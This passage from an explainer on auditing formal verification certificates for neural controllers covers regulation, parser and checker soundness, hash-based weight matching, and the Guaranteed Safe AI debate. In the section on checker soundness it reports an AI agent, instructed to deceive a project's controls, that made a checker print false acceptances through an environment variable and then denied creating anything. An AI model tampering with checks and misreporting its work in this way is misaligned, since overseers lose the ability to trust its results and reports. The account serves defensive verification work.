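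In Europe, EASA regards formal methods as one possible way to show that a neural network is stable and robust. In 2023 it published a study with Collins Aerospace that tried them on a network for estimating the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. That study provides evidence about a component, whereas a closed-loop certificate makes a broader claim that depends on a plant model. An applicant would probably have to negotiate with the authority, case by case, how much such a certificate counts.

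The EU AI Act affects aircraft only indirectly, through aviation rules that have to take its requirements into account. It applies directly to systems such as a neural controller that serves as a safety component in a gas or water network. The provider of such a system has to document its risk management, accuracy and robustness, and carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A certificate could go into the technical documentation as evidence of robustness, but the Act does not require formal proofs or specify how much weight they carry. Under the 2024 text, these duties applied from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws. The amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

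### Does the formula say what was meant?

Whatever the rules, an auditor with a valid certificate still has to establish that:

- the formula says what was meant;
- the model comes from this network and this plant;
- the deployed weights are the certified ones;
- the checker is sound.

No tool can settle whether the formula is right, because the intended requirement exists only in somebody's head or in an informal document. But the auditor can test the formula by deleting the transition from d1 to dock. If the verdict on AF dock does not change to "no", the formula or the labels are wrong. The auditor can also show engineers a few runs that satisfy the formula and ask whether they would accept them. A very slow run would reveal that AF dock sets no deadline.

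Many people who have to act on a certificate can't read one. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small neural network to explain certificates in plain English. To check an explanation, a second network tries to reconstruct the certificate from the text alone, and an ordinary program compares the result with the original. If the text mentions a state that the certificate doesn't contain, the comparison should reveal it.

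On 420 test certificates from financial compliance, 90.0% of the explanations passed, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models. Some failures were false alarms caused by the second network's errors. However, the 90.0% depends on choosing among several ways of generating the text, and the best single configuration reached only 61.7%.

An explanation can also pass the check while omitting states. For example, an explanation of the docking certificate could say that the vehicle always stays in d4, d3, d2 or dock. It would pass because each of these states is in the invariant, but without d1 the set is no longer an invariant, because d2 leads out of it. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measure coverage separately. Even a faithful explanation of AF dock would describe the wrong formula if the engineer had wanted a deadline. Such explanations are useful for deciding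 what to ask the developer, but an auditor should not approve a controller based on one.

### Does the model come from this network and this plant?

The auditor can repeat the modelling step or ask for proofs of the bounds on the network's output, and can also compare the model with recordings of the real vehicle. A more mundane risk is that two programs read the same file differently.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes several such cases from a project in which AI agents built verified proof checkers. In one, a solver called Sundance ignored the commands that limit how long an assumption stays in force. It answered "unsatisfiable" for a script whose only contradiction involved an assumption that had already lapsed, and wrote a proof. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof, which was valid for a different problem from the one in the script.

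Another case involved drat-trim, a widely used checker for SAT proofs. It reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so −010 becomes −8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the second condition written as −010, drat-trim reports a contradiction where there is none.

As with iSMC, the checker should work from the auditor's own copy of the model. The auditor should also test that every program in the chain reads the model the same way. A reviewer had found a crafted symbol that two of the project's parsers split differently, which had allowed a spurious query to count as both validated and certified. Philipp then compared the two parsers on a million generated inputs and a million altered ones.

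### Are these the certified weights?

Matching the weights is the easiest of the four tasks in principle. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The auditor records the hash of the weights the modeller used and compares it with the hash of the weights on the vehicle. If the weights are secret, a cryptographic commitment can serve the same purpose.

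The two files often differ for legitimate reasons. Deployment tools convert a network into another format, merge layers or quantize the weights, and any change to the file changes its hash. The modeller should therefore start from the converted file, so that the proof and the hash refer to the same thing. The hash should also cover everything else that affects the action, including the numerical library and any step that rounds the inputs to cell centres. Otherwise a software update could change the controller's behaviour without changing the hash.

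The auditor also can't trust a hash reported by the vehicle's own software, because a program written to deceive can report the string the auditor expects. The auditor needs to read the memory directly or rely on hardware that measures the software as it starts. Philipp's project had a similar weakness. It used hashes to protect critical files from the AI agents, but the agents ran under the same user account as the protection, so an agent could in principle have changed both a file and its recorded hash.

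### Is the checker sound?

An auditor can ask the SAT solver used in a witness-circuit check for a proof, but must still trust the program that checks that proof. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim. One of the other two accepted a proof's final step even when the reasons given for it did not lead to a contradiction.

Philipp's remedy is to have AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write new checkers and prove them sound. For most certificate formats, the agents write two checkers. They start with a specification, a soundness proof and a reference checker in Isabelle, then write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. A human reviews the specifications, but no human reads the code or the proofs. The fast checker for SAT proofs is about as fast as the best unverified one on one thread, and on eight threads it takes 0.38 times as long.

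Philipp tested the checkers by planting faults in them. It should worry auditors that a version with its exit calls swapped passed verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. It passed because the theorem covered the checking function but not the code that reports the answer. This version was never released. The agents then extended the verification to the choice of verdict, and it caught all 23 planted faults of this kind.

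That still left the few lines that print the verdict. An AI agent instructed to deceive the project's controls changed those lines so that an environment variable could replace the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. With the variable set, the altered checker printed an acceptance for a rejected proof, although its exit code still signalled a rejection. The project now freezes the files that contain the printing code and runs the checkers in an empty environment.

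The specifications and the parsers remain the weakest parts. One specification failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own tests had all passed each time. The original tests for the parser that reads bit-vector and floating-point problems missed 15 of 18 planted faults, and three of those could have led to wrong results. Nearly all the agents used the same AI model, so an author and a reviewer may have missed the same errors.

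Under DO-330 level 5, an aviation authority could, on paper, accept a checker whose code no human has read, because qualification covers the tool's operational requirements and test results but not how it was developed. Level 4 also covers the development process, and the rules were not written with AI agents in mind.

For a witness circuit, an auditor would need to trust such a checker instead of the SAT solver. The program that turns the circuit into SAT problems would still need separate verification.

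### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want evidence of this kind for AI systems far more general than a docking controller. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework for it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The developer supplies a world model, which predicts how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. For the docking vehicle, the plant model corresponds to the world model, the formula to the specification, and the certificate to the proof.

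Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, whereas the threats people worry about are physical. A strong guarantee would need an accurate model of the relevant part of the world and detailed data about its current state. Nobody has either for something like the human body. On this view, the proof is the easy part, and almost all the risk comes from errors in the world model. The headwind left out of the model is a small example.

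Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to such criticism in 2025 that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a model, which does not have to be perfect. She said the model can include its own uncertainty and use conservative assumptions, and that it only has to cover what matters for the task.

This fairly describes how the aircraft proofs work, but the narrow range of turn rates in the HorizontalCAS proof also shows the drawback of caution. A model that allows for more uncertainty is more likely to cover what really happens, but fewer controllers can be proved safe in it. For a vehicle approaching a docking station, there may well be a model that is cautious enough and still allows some controllers to be proved safe. It is much less clear that such a model exists for an AI system that talks to millions of people, where people disagree even about which variables to include.
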